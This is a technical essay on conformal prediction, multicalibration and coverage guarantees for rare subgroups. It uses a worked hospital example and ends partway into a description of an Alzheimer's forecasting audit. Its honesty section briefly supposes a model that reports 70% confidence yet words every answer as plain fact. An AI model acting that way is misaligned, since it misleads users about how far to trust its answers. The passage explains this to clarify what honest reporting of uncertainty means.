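# Guaranteed uncertainty for rare subgroups: what conformal prediction and multicalibration can promise, and whether it carries over to language models

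## What a guarantee about uncertainty says, and whom it covers

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of statistics and machine learning that studies how far to trust a prediction. A model that proposes a diagnosis or answers a question is sometimes wrong, and whoever acts on its output needs to know how often. Large modern models are too complicated for anyone to derive their error rates from first principles, so statisticians often treat the model as a black box, compare its outputs with known answers, and derive a guarantee from the comparison. Conformal prediction is a method of this kind. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces it to work by Gammerman, Vovk and others in 1998 and 1999. In 2002 Papadopoulos and colleagues added the simpler "split" version, which practitioners now use more often.

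A guarantee about uncertainty is usually an average over everyone a system serves. If a developer promises that the system's answers will be correct 95% of the time, they can be correct much less often for a small group without breaking the promise. Statisticians have tried to extend conformal prediction to such groups, and computer scientists have approached the same problem through multicalibration, a condition on confidence scores that dates from 2017.

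### Three ways to report uncertainty

*Honesty alignment* is a line of work on training language models to state their confidence in their answers. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sets the standard for that confidence: if the model reports 80%, the answer should have an 80% chance of being correct.

A model can return a prediction set instead of a single answer. This is a list of candidate answers that should contain the true one with a stated probability. For a numerical quantity, the set is usually an interval. A long list or a wide interval indicates high uncertainty.

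The system can also abstain, meaning it declines to answer and leaves the case to someone else. A prediction set that lists every possible answer also amounts to an abstention, since it always contains the truth but gives the reader no information.

A hospital might have a model that reads a patient's record and assigns a probability to each of many possible diagnoses. Suppose the staff have kept the records of 5,000 past patients with confirmed diagnoses out of the model's training. These records are the *calibration data*, labelled cases used only to set thresholds or correct confidence scores. The hospital wants prediction sets that contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time. About 0.5% of its patients have an inherited disorder that makes common illnesses look different, so the calibration data include roughly 25 patients with the disorder.

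### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The method needs a *nonconformity score*, a number that measures how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction. For a diagnosis, the score can be one minus the probability the model assigns to it, so a diagnosis assigned 70% scores 0.30 and one assigned 2% scores 0.98. For numerical predictions, a common choice is the distance between the predicted and actual values.

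1. It fixes the model and the score before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each of the 5,000 calibration patients it computes the score of the *true* diagnosis.
3. It sorts the 5,000 scores from lowest to highest and picks the one at rank ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉, where n is the number of calibration cases, 1−α is the target and the brackets mean rounding up. Here 0.95 × 5,001 = 4,750.95, so the threshold is the 4,751st score.
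4. For a new patient it lists every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the 4,751st score is 0.93, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 7%. The set may contain one diagnosis for a clear case and half a dozen for an unclear one.

The proof that this works requires only one assumption, *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration patients and the new patient would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one population satisfy it, and so do random draws without replacement from a fixed list, even though those draws are not independent.

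Call the new patient's score, computed for the true diagnosis, S. Together with the calibration scores it makes 5,001 numbers, and by exchangeability S is equally likely to hold any rank among them (assume for now that no two scores are equal). So S is among the lowest 4,751 with probability 4,751/5,001, which is just over 95%. When that happens, at most 4,750 calibration scores lie below S, so S cannot exceed the 4,751st calibration score. When it does not happen, at least 4,751 calibration scores lie below S, and S is above the threshold. The true diagnosis is therefore in the set exactly when S is among the lowest 4,751:

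P(Y ∈ C(X)) = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉ / (n+1) ≥ 1−α

Here X is the patient's record, Y is the true diagnosis and C(X) is the prediction set. The "+1" accounts for the new patient's place in the ranking. Ties between scores can raise coverage but never push it below the target. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1), which is 0.02 percentage points for the hospital.

The argument does not depend on the quality of the model. The sets from a terrible model still have 95% coverage, but they are enormous. Statisticians call the guarantee *distribution-free* because it holds for every possible data distribution, given exchangeability.

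However, the 95% is an average over both who the next patient is and which 5,000 patients happened to be in the calibration data. An unlucky calibration sample gives a threshold that is too low for everyone who comes later. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of a fixed threshold's coverage, assuming independent draws without ties. With 5,000 cases, its standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points. The hospital's long-run coverage will therefore probably lie between 94.4% and 95.6%, so 5,000 cases are plenty for the population as a whole.

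### Coverage on average, in a group, and for each patient

*Coverage* is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer. The proof above delivers *marginal coverage*, which averages over everyone the system serves:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1−α

*Group-conditional coverage* asks for the target among the members of one stated group G:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≥ 1−α

The strongest form is *pointwise coverage*, which asks for it at each individual input value x:

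P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1−α for every x

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the difference between marginal and pointwise coverage with a doctor who tells a patient to expect a drop in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg. Under 95% marginal coverage, such predictions are right for 95% of patients overall. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, provided that they are right for slightly more than 95% of older patients. Pointwise coverage would rule this out by requiring each patient's interval to be right with 95% probability given that patient's age, history and symptoms. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee this with useful intervals when inputs vary continuously.

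The neglected group may also be the one that matters most to the user. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts how strongly candidate drugs bind to their target. Its prediction sets can achieve the intended marginal coverage while understating the uncertainty for the most promising compounds, which are the ones a chemist will make.

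Gibbs and colleagues also put the three kinds of coverage on one scale. Give each patient a weight f(X) that depends on the record, and require

E[ f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1−α)) ] = 0

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the truth and 0 if it does not. If the equation holds for a constant weight, coverage is right on average. If it holds for a weight of 1 inside a group and 0 outside, coverage is right in that group. Pointwise coverage corresponds to the equation holding for every possible weighting. (With an equals sign the coverage is exactly 1−α, where the definitions above only ask for at least that much.) Between a single constant weight and all conceivable weights there is a lot of room, and most of the useful guarantees for subgroups lie somewhere in it.

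### How the average hides a group of 25

Simple arithmetic gives the worst case. Let π be the group's share of all cases, c the coverage inside the group and d the coverage outside it. Marginal coverage means that

πc + (1−π)d ≥ 1−α

Since d cannot exceed 1, c must be at least 1 − α/π. The group can therefore fall short of the target by as much as

(1−α) − (1 − α/π) = α(1−π)/π

and no further. Barber and colleagues use the same inequality in one of their proofs, put in terms of errors: the misses inside a group cannot outnumber the misses overall. Once the group's share drops to α or below, the bound stops protecting it at all, and the only remaining limit is that coverage cannot go below zero. At a target of 95% the figures are these:

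| Group's share of cases | Members among 5,000 | Largest shortfall (percentage points) | Lowest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 5 | 90% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 20 | 75% |
| 10% | 500 | 45 | 50% |
| 5% | 250 | 95 | 0% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 95 (the formula gives 995) | 0% |

A 95% promise allows 250 misses in 5,000 cases. If the set is wrong for all 25 patients with the inherited disorder, those misses use a tenth of the allowance, and the other 4,975 patients need coverage of only 95.5% to make up for it. In principle, the hospital could meet the 95% promise with no coverage at all for ten separate groups of this size.

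Such a failure barely changes the threshold. Suppose the model always gives the true diagnosis of these 25 patients a tiny probability, so that all 25 scores lie above the threshold. If the hospital removed these patients from its calibration data and ran the procedure again, the threshold would move from the 4,751st score to the 4,728th in the same ordering. The group affects the sets its own members will receive only through this shift of 23 places.

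This is the worst case, and a rare group's coverage may be much better. If its scores are spread like everyone else's, its coverage will also be close to 95%. But there is reason to expect lower coverage when a model is trained for overall performance. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender whose learning algorithm optimizes overall returns. Training may focus on the population at large, where the gains are, and produce a model that gives everyone in a poorer community the same low chance of repaying a loan. Training a hospital model for overall accuracy can neglect a rare group in a similar way, because getting 0.5% of patients right adds at most half a percentage point to the model's accuracy. We can't tell from the overall coverage figure whether this has happened.

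### Calibration and multicalibration

Confidence numbers have their own version of the problem. Let f(X) be the confidence that the system attaches to its answer, and let Y now be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The system is *calibrated* if, of the answers given with confidence p, a fraction p are correct:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

Suppose the hospital's model reports 90% confidence for 1,000 of the 5,000 patients and is correct for 900 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated at 90%. All 25 patients with the inherited disorder could still be among the 100 errors. The model would then be wrong for every patient with the disorder and correct for 92% of the other 975.

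Calibration is quite a weak property. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a model which ignores its input and always reports the overall frequency is perfectly calibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a similar example to argue for a stronger condition. Suppose an event is certain for half of a population and impossible for the other half, and a predictor outputs 1/2 for everyone. The predictor is calibrated on the whole population but badly wrong about each half, even if the halves are easy to tell apart from the data.

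Their remedy, *multicalibration*, requires calibration inside every group of a chosen collection at once. Up to a tolerance ε, for every group G in the collection and every confidence value p:

| P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, X ∈ G) − p | ≤ ε

The groups may overlap, so one patient can count as a woman, as a person over 70 and as someone with the inherited disorder, and the condition applies to each of these groups. The collection can be very large. It might contain every group defined by some combination of four recorded attributes, without anyone having to list them. The formal definition exempts up to a fraction ε of each group's members, so a few people with an unusual confidence value can't make a predictor fail it. The learning results also assume that each group makes up at least a minimum share of the population. Within those limits, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that an algorithm can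 learn such a predictor from labelled examples.

A related condition for prediction sets, *multivalid coverage*, requires the target coverage within every chosen group and, within each group, at every threshold value the method uses. A method whose threshold varies from patient to patient then cannot offset sets that are too small for some members of a group with sets that are too large for others.

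### Unrecorded groups and unlabelled data

So far we have assumed that the hospital can tell which patients belong to the group. If its records have no entry for the inherited disorder, the patients who have it form an *unrecorded group*, meaning that they are in the data, with their diagnoses, but nothing identifies them as members of the group. The hospital can't tell which 25 of the 5,000 scores are theirs, so it can't set a separate threshold for them or measure how well the existing one works for them.

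*Unlabelled data* lack the true answer. The hospital might have another 200,000 records in which the disorder is carefully noted but no one confirmed the diagnosis. These would show how common the group is (around 1,000 people) and what its records look like. They would not yield any nonconformity scores, because the score in step 2 requires the true diagnosis.

Having too few labeled patients with a disorder and having a group that nobody recorded are both gaps in the data, so they are easy to confuse, but they need different solutions. Researchers with enough money and expert time can label more patients with the disorder, but more labels will not reveal an unrecorded group.

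### Two meanings of "honest"

Researchers often call a good statement of uncertainty "honest", and the word has two separate histories. In statistics it goes back to Li (1989), in *Honest Confidence Regions for Nonparametric Regression*, where the problem was to draw a region that contains an unknown curve with a stated probability. A region of this kind is honest if its coverage holds over a whole class of possible truths, including the least favourable one. Robins and van der Vaart (2006), in *Adaptive Nonparametric Confidence Sets*, write the condition as

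lim inf (n→∞) inf (θ ∈ Θ) P_θ(θ ∈ Ĉ_n) ≥ 1−α

where θ is the unknown truth, Θ the class of truths deemed possible and Ĉ_n the region computed from n observations. What matters is the order of the two operations. For each sample size one first looks for the worst θ, and only then lets the sample grow. A weaker condition would let coverage approach 95% separately for each θ, with no common sample size at which it is good for all of them. At any n that a researcher actually has, some truths could then be badly covered.

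Researchers still draw this distinction. For example, *Closed-form estimation and uniform inference in additively separable triangular models* (2026) proves a bound on coverage error at a single distribution, but notes that this does not establish honesty because the constant in the bound changes with the distribution.

Li showed that the size of a region that is honest in this sense cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times at the usual square-root rate. Honesty also depends on the choice of function class. *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable* (2016) explains, for one common problem in economics, that no method can be both valid and informative if the unknown function may do anything between two observed points. Robins and van der Vaart nonetheless keep the honesty requirement because,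 in their view, a confidence set without it hardly deserves the name.

An AI system's honesty depends on what it asserts and whether it has grounds for asserting it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) distinguishes this from accuracy, because a model can be right most of the time and still be dishonest if it never acknowledges the limits of its knowledge. Developers have adopted this kind of honesty as a design goal. Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Zvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists "calibrated" among that document's components of honesty.

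Calibration alone does not ensure that a model conveys its uncertainty to users, though. *The Polite Liar* (2025) considers a model that reports 70% confidence on 50 questions and gets exactly 35 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. If it still words all 50 answers as plain fact, it misleads its users. Conversely, a model can hedge carefully even though no one has checked its hedges against labelled cases.

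Guarantees of coverage and calibration concern honesty in the statistical sense. They are properties of a procedure and do not depend on the model's sincerity or self-knowledge. Split conformal prediction meets a stricter standard than the formula above, because its marginal coverage holds for every distribution and at every sample size, not only as n grows. Its task is easier, though, because it has to cover a future outcome rather than an unknown curve. This kind of honesty concerns the range of distributions over which a statement holds, not which people the statement is about. The hospital's 95% can therefore be honest in Li's sense and still provide no coverage at all for the 25 patients with the inherited disorder.

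## Choosing a promise that can be kept

Promising pointwise coverage would be the simplest way to protect the 25 patients with the inherited disorder, but as noted earlier, useful prediction sets can't achieve it without assumptions about the data. Pointwise coverage would make groups unnecessary, because sets that are right 95% of the time for each person are also right 95% of the time in any group.

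### Why no method can cover every individual

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proved this for inputs that are not atoms. An atom is an exact input value with positive probability, so it appears repeatedly in a large enough sample. If the hospital recorded only blood type, every input would be an atom, but full records with dozens of laboratory values almost never repeat.

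Suppose a method has pointwise coverage of 1−α for every distribution. Vovk showed that its prediction set for a numerical quantity must then have infinite length with probability at least 1−α at almost every non-atomic input. If the answer comes from a finite list, the set must contain each candidate with probability at least 1−α, whatever the record contains. With 200 possible diagnoses and a 95% target, the average set would contain at least 190 of them. This holds even for distributions where the record determines the diagnosis.

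The proof assumes, for contradiction, that for some range of records the method leaves lupus out of the set more than 5% of the time. Within that range, we can choose a region that contains only one patient in a million. The chance that any of the 5,000 calibration patients comes from this region is about 0.5%, and a smaller region would make it as low as we like. A second hospital could be identical to the first except that everyone in the region has lupus. Its calibration data would almost always look the same, so the method would still leave out lupus more than 5% of the time. At the second hospital, each of those omissions is an error, so coverage in the region falls below 95%.

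The method can't distinguish the two hospitals, so it has to include lupus at both. The same argument applies to every other diagnosis. For numerical predictions, Vovk spreads the true values in the tiny region evenly over an enormous interval, so any prediction set of limited length nearly always misses them.

A method can satisfy the promise uselessly by ignoring the record and returning the set of all possible answers with probability 95% and the empty set otherwise. Vovk uses this example to show that the bound cannot be tightened. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same impossibility result by rewriting pointwise coverage as marginal coverage over a different family of distributions.

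So if a developer claims 95% coverage for each individual and the prediction sets are small, the claim must depend on an assumption about the data or hold only approximately, and the buyer should ask which.

### Every subgroup above a minimum size

Barber, Candès and their co-authors studied a weaker promise. It ignores groups whose share of the population is below some δ and requires the target for all the others, however anyone defines them:

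P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≥ 1−α for every group G with P(X ∈ G) ≥ δ

Setting δ = 1 gives marginal coverage, and letting δ shrink to zero gives pointwise coverage. The hospital needs δ = 0.005 to include patients with the inherited disorder.

There is an easy way to keep this promise, which is to run split conformal prediction with an error allowance of αδ instead of α. Barber and colleagues prove in three lines that this is enough. For any group G with a share of at least δ,

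αδ ≥ P(Y ∉ C(X))

≥ P(Y ∉ C(X) and X ∈ G)

≥ δ · P(Y ∉ C(X) | X ∈ G)

Dividing by δ gives an error rate of at most α inside the group. Errors are kept so rare overall that even if all of them fell in the group, it would still have 95% coverage.

For the hospital, αδ is 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025, so it needs marginal coverage of 99.975%. The threshold is finite only if the rank ⌈(1−αδ)(n+1)⌉ is at most n, which requires at least 3,999 calibration cases. With 5,000 cases, the rank is 0.99975 × 5,001 = 4,999.75, rounded up to 5,000, so the threshold is the largest calibration score. This would remain true until the hospital had 7,999 cases.

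This threshold has marginal coverage of at least 5,000/5,001, so the sets miss the truth for at most about 0.02% of patients. Even if all of those patients had the disorder, the error rate within the group would be only about 4%. These figures are averages over possible calibration samples. If the draws are independent and there are no ties, using the largest of 5,000 scores as the threshold gives marginal coverage below 99.975% in about 29% of samples.

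The method doesn't use group membership, so it protects the patients with the disorder even if nobody recorded who they are. But everyone else gets larger sets, and a single strange case or mislabelled record can set the threshold for all patients. If the largest score is 0.9999, every set will include all diagnoses to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.01%.

For numerical predictions, raising coverage widens the interval more when large errors are more common. If errors follow a normal distribution, going from 95% to 99.975% coverage nearly doubles the interval's width, from 1.96 to 3.66 standard deviations on each side. If they follow Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, a standard model of data with frequent extreme values, the same increase in coverage makes the interval almost 15 times as wide.

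### Why nothing does much better

One might hope that a cleverer method could keep the same promise with shorter intervals. Barber and colleagues proved that the possible saving is very small. Let L(q) be the shortest average length that someone who knew the true distribution could achieve with marginal coverage q. Any method that keeps the promise for every distribution must satisfy

average length ≥ min over c between 0 and 1 of [(1−α)/(1−cα)] · L(1−cαδ)

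whenever the inputs have no atoms. The number c describes a randomized version of the easy method, which aims for even higher marginal coverage and occasionally returns an empty set on purpose. At α = 0.05 the fraction is never below 0.95, and L(1−cαδ) is never below L(1−αδ). So the intervals must be at least 95% as long as the shortest ones with 99.975% marginal coverage.

The reason is that "every subgroup" includes groups that nobody could identify in advance, such as the 0.5% of patients whose outcomes turn out to be the most surprising given their records. The promise covers groups defined by records, and if no two patients share a record, listing these patients' records defines exactly this group. Barber and colleagues make this precise by drawing the calibration cases and the new case from a very long finite list. The method must then cover 95% of the most surprising 0.5% of outcomes,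 so its intervals must extend far into the tails.

Barber and colleagues conclude that the promise is impossible to keep in a meaningful way. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) describes the same result more favourably, saying that non-trivial prediction is possible for groups above a minimum size, but always as a "trivial corollary" of ordinary conformal prediction. The practical question for the hospital is whether sets based on the largest score would still be useful to a doctor, which it can check on its own data before promising anything.

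### Restricting the collection of groups

Doctors care about coverage for people with a certain disorder, people in an age band or people who resemble the patient in front of them, rather than for arbitrary lists of records. If the hospital chooses such groups in advance and promises coverage only for them, the impossibility argument may no longer apply. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several partial ways around the impossibility, including guarantees for stated groups, guarantees for each true answer, and the weighted equation of Gibbs and colleagues.

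Vovk tested a guarantee that holds separately for each true label on a spam filter, using 999 calibration messages, 1,000 test messages and a target error rate of 5%. Over eight random splits, a single threshold gave an average error rate of 3.6% for genuine email and 9.1% for spam. When Vovk calibrated the two classes separately, the rates were 5.1% and 5.2%. The filter then returned both labels slightly more often, for 1.2% of messages instead of 0.4%.

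A collection can also be infinite, like the set of all possible age ranges. The relevant measure is then its *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which describes how flexibly the groups can separate people. It is the largest number of people for which the groups can pick out every possible subset. With two patients aged 30 and 60, some age range contains neither, some contains only the first, some only the second, and some both. With any three patients of different ages, a range that includes the youngest and the oldest must also include the one in between, so the VC dimension of age ranges is 2.

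Many medical scores add up d measurements with different weights and compare the total with a cutoff. The collection of all groups defined this way has VC dimension d+1. So does the collection of all groups of patients within some Euclidean distance of a given patient, calculated from the d measurements.

Barber and colleagues proved that if a collection of groups can separate almost every set of 2n+2 cases in every possible way, the lower bound on length is the same as for all subgroups, so restricting the groups to that collection gains nothing. The number 2n+2 comes from the argument about surprising outcomes, which uses n+1 surprising cases, n+1 others and a group that separates them. For the hospital, 2n+2 is 10,002, and weighted scores can separate that many cases when there are 10,001 measurements per patient. Twenty laboratory values are far too few, but a medical scan can easily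 have more than 10,001 pixels. The result applies to methods whose guarantee holds for all exchangeable data. For guarantees limited to independent draws, Barber and colleagues could show the same bound only when the VC dimension is much larger than n².

They also give a version of split conformal prediction that has the promised coverage for any collection of groups. The collection's VC dimension affects only how wide the intervals are. If it is well below δn/log²n, the intervals are nearly the same as those the method would produce from the true distribution of the model's errors in every group.

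This condition is hard to meet for rare groups. In the hospital's case δn is 25 and log²n is about 73, so the ratio is 0.34. Even a collection of one group and the whole population has a VC dimension of 1, which is more than this ratio, so the theorem gives the hospital no information about the size of its sets. To allow every weighted score of 20 measurements at a minimum share of 0.5%, the hospital would need about 770,000 calibration cases, if the unspecified constant in the theorem were 1. General bounds like this are loose, and for a single recorded group, counting that group's cases directly is better.

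### Inputs that repeat and relationships that are smooth

Pointwise coverage is possible at atoms, which are individual inputs with positive probability. As Vovk points out, a method can ignore all calibration cases except those whose input exactly matches the new patient's, and its prediction sets will be narrow if there are enough such cases.

This works only if the values repeat often. Ten yes-or-no questions define 1,024 kinds of patient, so 5,000 calibration cases provide about five of each on average. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) extends the impossibility result to discrete inputs when each value has a probability on the order of 1/n, because a sample of size n will probably miss many of the values. Rounding the laboratory values would make the hospital's inputs discrete, but they would still repeat too rarely.

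The other option is to assume something about the distribution. Vovk cites earlier work that achieves pointwise coverage with useful sets under a linear model with normally distributed errors. A milder assumption is smoothness, which means that patients with similar records have similar distributions of outcomes. Lei and Wasserman divide the possible inputs into cells and guarantee coverage within each cell. They make the cells smaller as the data grow, and under smoothness and some technical conditions, coverage at each point approaches the target. If the smoothness assumption is wrong, the guarantees within cells and on average still hold.

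*A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) bounds how far many existing methods can be from pointwise coverage. The bound has three terms, for error in estimating the score, the limited number of calibration cases, and the difference between the threshold a method uses and the right threshold for the individual. Coverage approaches the target as all three shrink.

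I would be wary of relying on smoothness for a rare disorder. The lupus example shows that calibration data cannot rule out an abrupt change in a region they don't cover, and a gene variant that changes how common illnesses look could cause one. Barber and colleagues leave open whether a method could protect small groups when the distribution is well behaved and fall back to marginal coverage when it is not.

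### The same limits for probabilities

The hospital may prefer to report a probability rather than a set. Suppose it wants an interval that has a 95% chance of containing a patient's true probability of disease, given their record. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, found a severe limit even when the 95% only has to hold on average over patients. If an interval has this guarantee for every distribution, then whenever no single record has positive probability, the interval must also contain the outcome itself, coded as 0 or 1, with probability at least 95%.

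An individual patient's probability is difficult to bound because each record appears only once. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of the disease. The data would look the same if a random half of the patients were certain to have it and the rest were certain not to. An interval for a patient's probability that is valid in both cases has to include 0 and 1 most of the time.

Barber calculated the minimum average length of these intervals. If everyone has the same true probability, equal to t or 1 − t with α < t ≤ 1/2, the minimum is 1 − α/(2t). With α = 0.05, the minimum is 0.95 when the true probability is 50% and 0.75 when it is 90%, while an interval covering every possible probability has length 1. More calibration data would not lower these minimums.

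Repeated inputs help here even when most possible inputs never occur in the sample. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, studied intervals for the average outcome at a given input, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of a yes. If the inputs take M equally common values and the sample has n cases, the shortest possible length scales as M^(1/4)/n^(1/2), so it can shrink towards zero if M is much smaller than n². With 5,000 patients and 10,000 possible records, about 61% of the records would never occur in the sample, but about 1,250 pairs of patients would share a record. These pairs help distinguish the two situations above, because two patients with the same record and different outcomes show that the record does not determine the outcome.

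Calibration is a weaker requirement because it concerns everyone who receives the same confidence value, but Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved that some popular corrections cannot guarantee it. Platt scaling passes the model's score through a fitted S-shaped curve, and temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a fitted constant. Both keep different confidence values different, so if the original values never repeat, the corrected ones don't either. A guarantee that holds with 95% probability for every distribution must allow a gap of at least 22.5 percentage points between the corrected confidence and the true frequency, however large the calibration set. These corrections may still work well on a particular dataset, but the developer has to test them there.

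The solution is again to use fewer groups. *Binning* sorts cases into a fixed number of bins by their original confidence and reports the observed frequency in each bin. Gupta and colleagues showed that, with probability at least 1−α, the error in every bin is at most

√(2V·ln(3B/α)/N) + 3·ln(3B/α)/N

where B is the number of bins, N is the number of calibration cases in the bin and V is the variance of their outcomes. If the hospital has ten bins with 500 cases each, this is at most about 12 percentage points at α = 0.05. For a single bin containing only the 25 patients with the disorder, it can be as much as 78 points.

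## Counting the labelled cases a recorded group needs

If the hospital's records show who has the inherited disorder, it can run split conformal prediction twice, once on the 25 calibration patients with the disorder and once on the other 4,975. Each new patient then gets their own group's threshold. This method, called *Mondrian conformal prediction*, requires every case to belong to exactly one group.

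Vovk showed that using a separate threshold for each group makes the guarantee hold within every group, provided that the group's calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Groups may depend on the record, the true answer (as in the spam filter described earlier) or both, and each can have its own target.

### How coverage depends on the number of cases

Let n be the number of calibration cases in the group, and let the threshold be the k-th lowest of their scores. The ranking argument for split conformal prediction then applies inside the group, so without ties

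P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) = k/(n+1)

This formula does not include the group's share of the population. With 25 cases and a 95% target, the rank is 0.95 × 26 = 24.7, rounded up to 25. The threshold is therefore the largest of the 25 scores, and average coverage is 25/26, or 96.2%.

The rank ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉ must not exceed n, because there are only n scores to choose from. This requires α(n+1) ≥ 1, so the group needs at least ⌈1/α⌉ − 1 cases. That is 9 cases for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

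With fewer cases, even setting the threshold at the largest score gives coverage of only n/(n+1), which is 90.9% for a group of ten. For numerical predictions, doubling or tripling that score would not restore the guarantee, because it must hold for every distribution, including those with rare values far larger than the rest. Only an infinite threshold meets the guarantee, and using one amounts to abstaining. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) states this rule for methods that calibrate each class separately.

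The hospital's 25 cases are not far above the minimum of 19. In about 9% of random draws of 5,000 patients, fewer than 19 would have the disorder. Dividing the group by sex would leave about 12 patients in each half, which is below the minimum. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) describes this as a general problem with finer groups, which fragment the calibration data and make the thresholds unstable.

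### A promise for the calibration sample in hand

Like the 95% for the whole population, the 96.2% is an average over possible calibration samples. With 5,000 cases, an unlucky sample barely affected coverage, but with 25 the effect is large.

If the threshold is the largest of the group's 25 calibration scores, the group's true coverage is below 95% exactly when all 25 scores come from the lowest 95% of the group's score distribution. For independent draws, the probability of this is 0.95^25, or about 28%.

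For a general rank k, the coverage of a fixed threshold follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution, again assuming independent draws without ties. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) give the example of a class with ten calibration cases and a 90% target, whose coverage has about an 11% chance of being below 80%. They call it somewhat paradoxical that a method with a guarantee for every class can cover a substantial fraction of the classes poorly on any given calibration sample. A hospital with 100 recorded groups of 25 patients each should expect about 28 groups to have coverage below 95%, even though the average guarantee holds for all 100.

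Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, encountered the problem in aircraft design, where engineers want separate error estimates for regions of an aircraft on which they have little data. In their simulation with 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, about 46% of samples gave coverage below 90%, and about 10% gave coverage below 86%. They propose fixing a minimum acceptable coverage and choosing the rank so that the sample in hand reaches it with a stated confidence:

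P(coverage in the group ≥ 1−α) ≥ 1−δ

The probability is over the draw of the calibration sample, and δ is the accepted risk of drawing a sample for which the guarantee fails. Vovk studied the same kind of guarantee in 2012 as "training conditional validity". *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) calls it PAC-style, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

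To find the number of cases it needs, call a score extreme if it belongs to the top α of the group's distribution. Coverage falls below 1−α exactly when at most n−k of the n calibration scores are extreme. The number of extreme scores is binomial, so the condition is

P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ n−k) ≤ δ

If the threshold is the largest score, then k = n and the condition becomes (1−α)^n ≤ δ. At 95% coverage and 95% confidence, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the group needs 59 cases. This is a binomial tolerance limit, which Vovk links to Samuel Wilks's 1941 work on tolerance limits.

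The 59 cases are enough only if the hospital uses the largest of their scores. The usual rule would choose the 57th-smallest, and coverage would then fall below 95% in 43% of samples. For the same guarantee, the hospital needs 93 cases to use the second-largest score and 124 to use the third-largest.

| Cases in the group | Score used as threshold | Average coverage | Samples with coverage below 95% | Coverage reached with 95% confidence |
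|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | largest | 95.0% | 38% | 85.4% |
| 25 | largest | 96.2% | 28% | 88.7% |
| 59 | 57th (usual rule) | 95.0% | 43% | 89.7% |
| 59 | largest | 98.3% | 5% | 95.0% |
| 100 | 96th (usual rule) | 95.0% | 44% | 91.1% |
| 1,000 | 951st (usual rule) | 95.0% | 48% | 93.8% |

Under the usual rule, adding cases makes a shortfall smaller but not much rarer. Vovk advises against letting a typical group fall below about 100 cases.

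Small groups also need the exact binomial calculation. Vovk gives a simpler formula that adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the target error rate. For the 25 patients, this adds 24 percentage points, so the formula only guarantees an error rate below 29%, while the exact calculation gives a bound of 11.3%.

The hospital can therefore promise 88.7% coverage for the disorder with 95% confidence, or it can collect more cases. If it drew patients at random from the whole population, it would need about 11,800 labelled records to get 59 with the disorder on average, and about 14,400 to be 95% sure of getting at least 59. Because membership is recorded, the hospital can instead select patients with the disorder directly, which takes far fewer new labels. About 1,000 of the 200,000 unlabelled records belong to such patients. If they come from the same population as the original 25, the hospital can pick 34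 of them at random and have specialists confirm their diagnoses.

### The Alzheimer's audit

Medical researchers have begun to set thresholds for groups this way. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands*, Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues (2025) forecast the volumes of two brain structures that change as Alzheimer's disease progresses. They calibrated separate prediction bands by sex, race, diagnosis, education and a genetic risk factor.

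*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) audited how such methods perform in high-risk subgroups of two cohorts of research volunteers. The ADNI cohort had 400 people with 26 measurements each, covering amyloid and tau proteins, neurodegeneration and cognition. The OASIS-3 cohort had 658 people with seven measurements each. Two quite different forecasting models predicted the measurements 12, 24 and 48 months after a single first visit. A later visit counted as a success only if every audited measurement lay inside its band.

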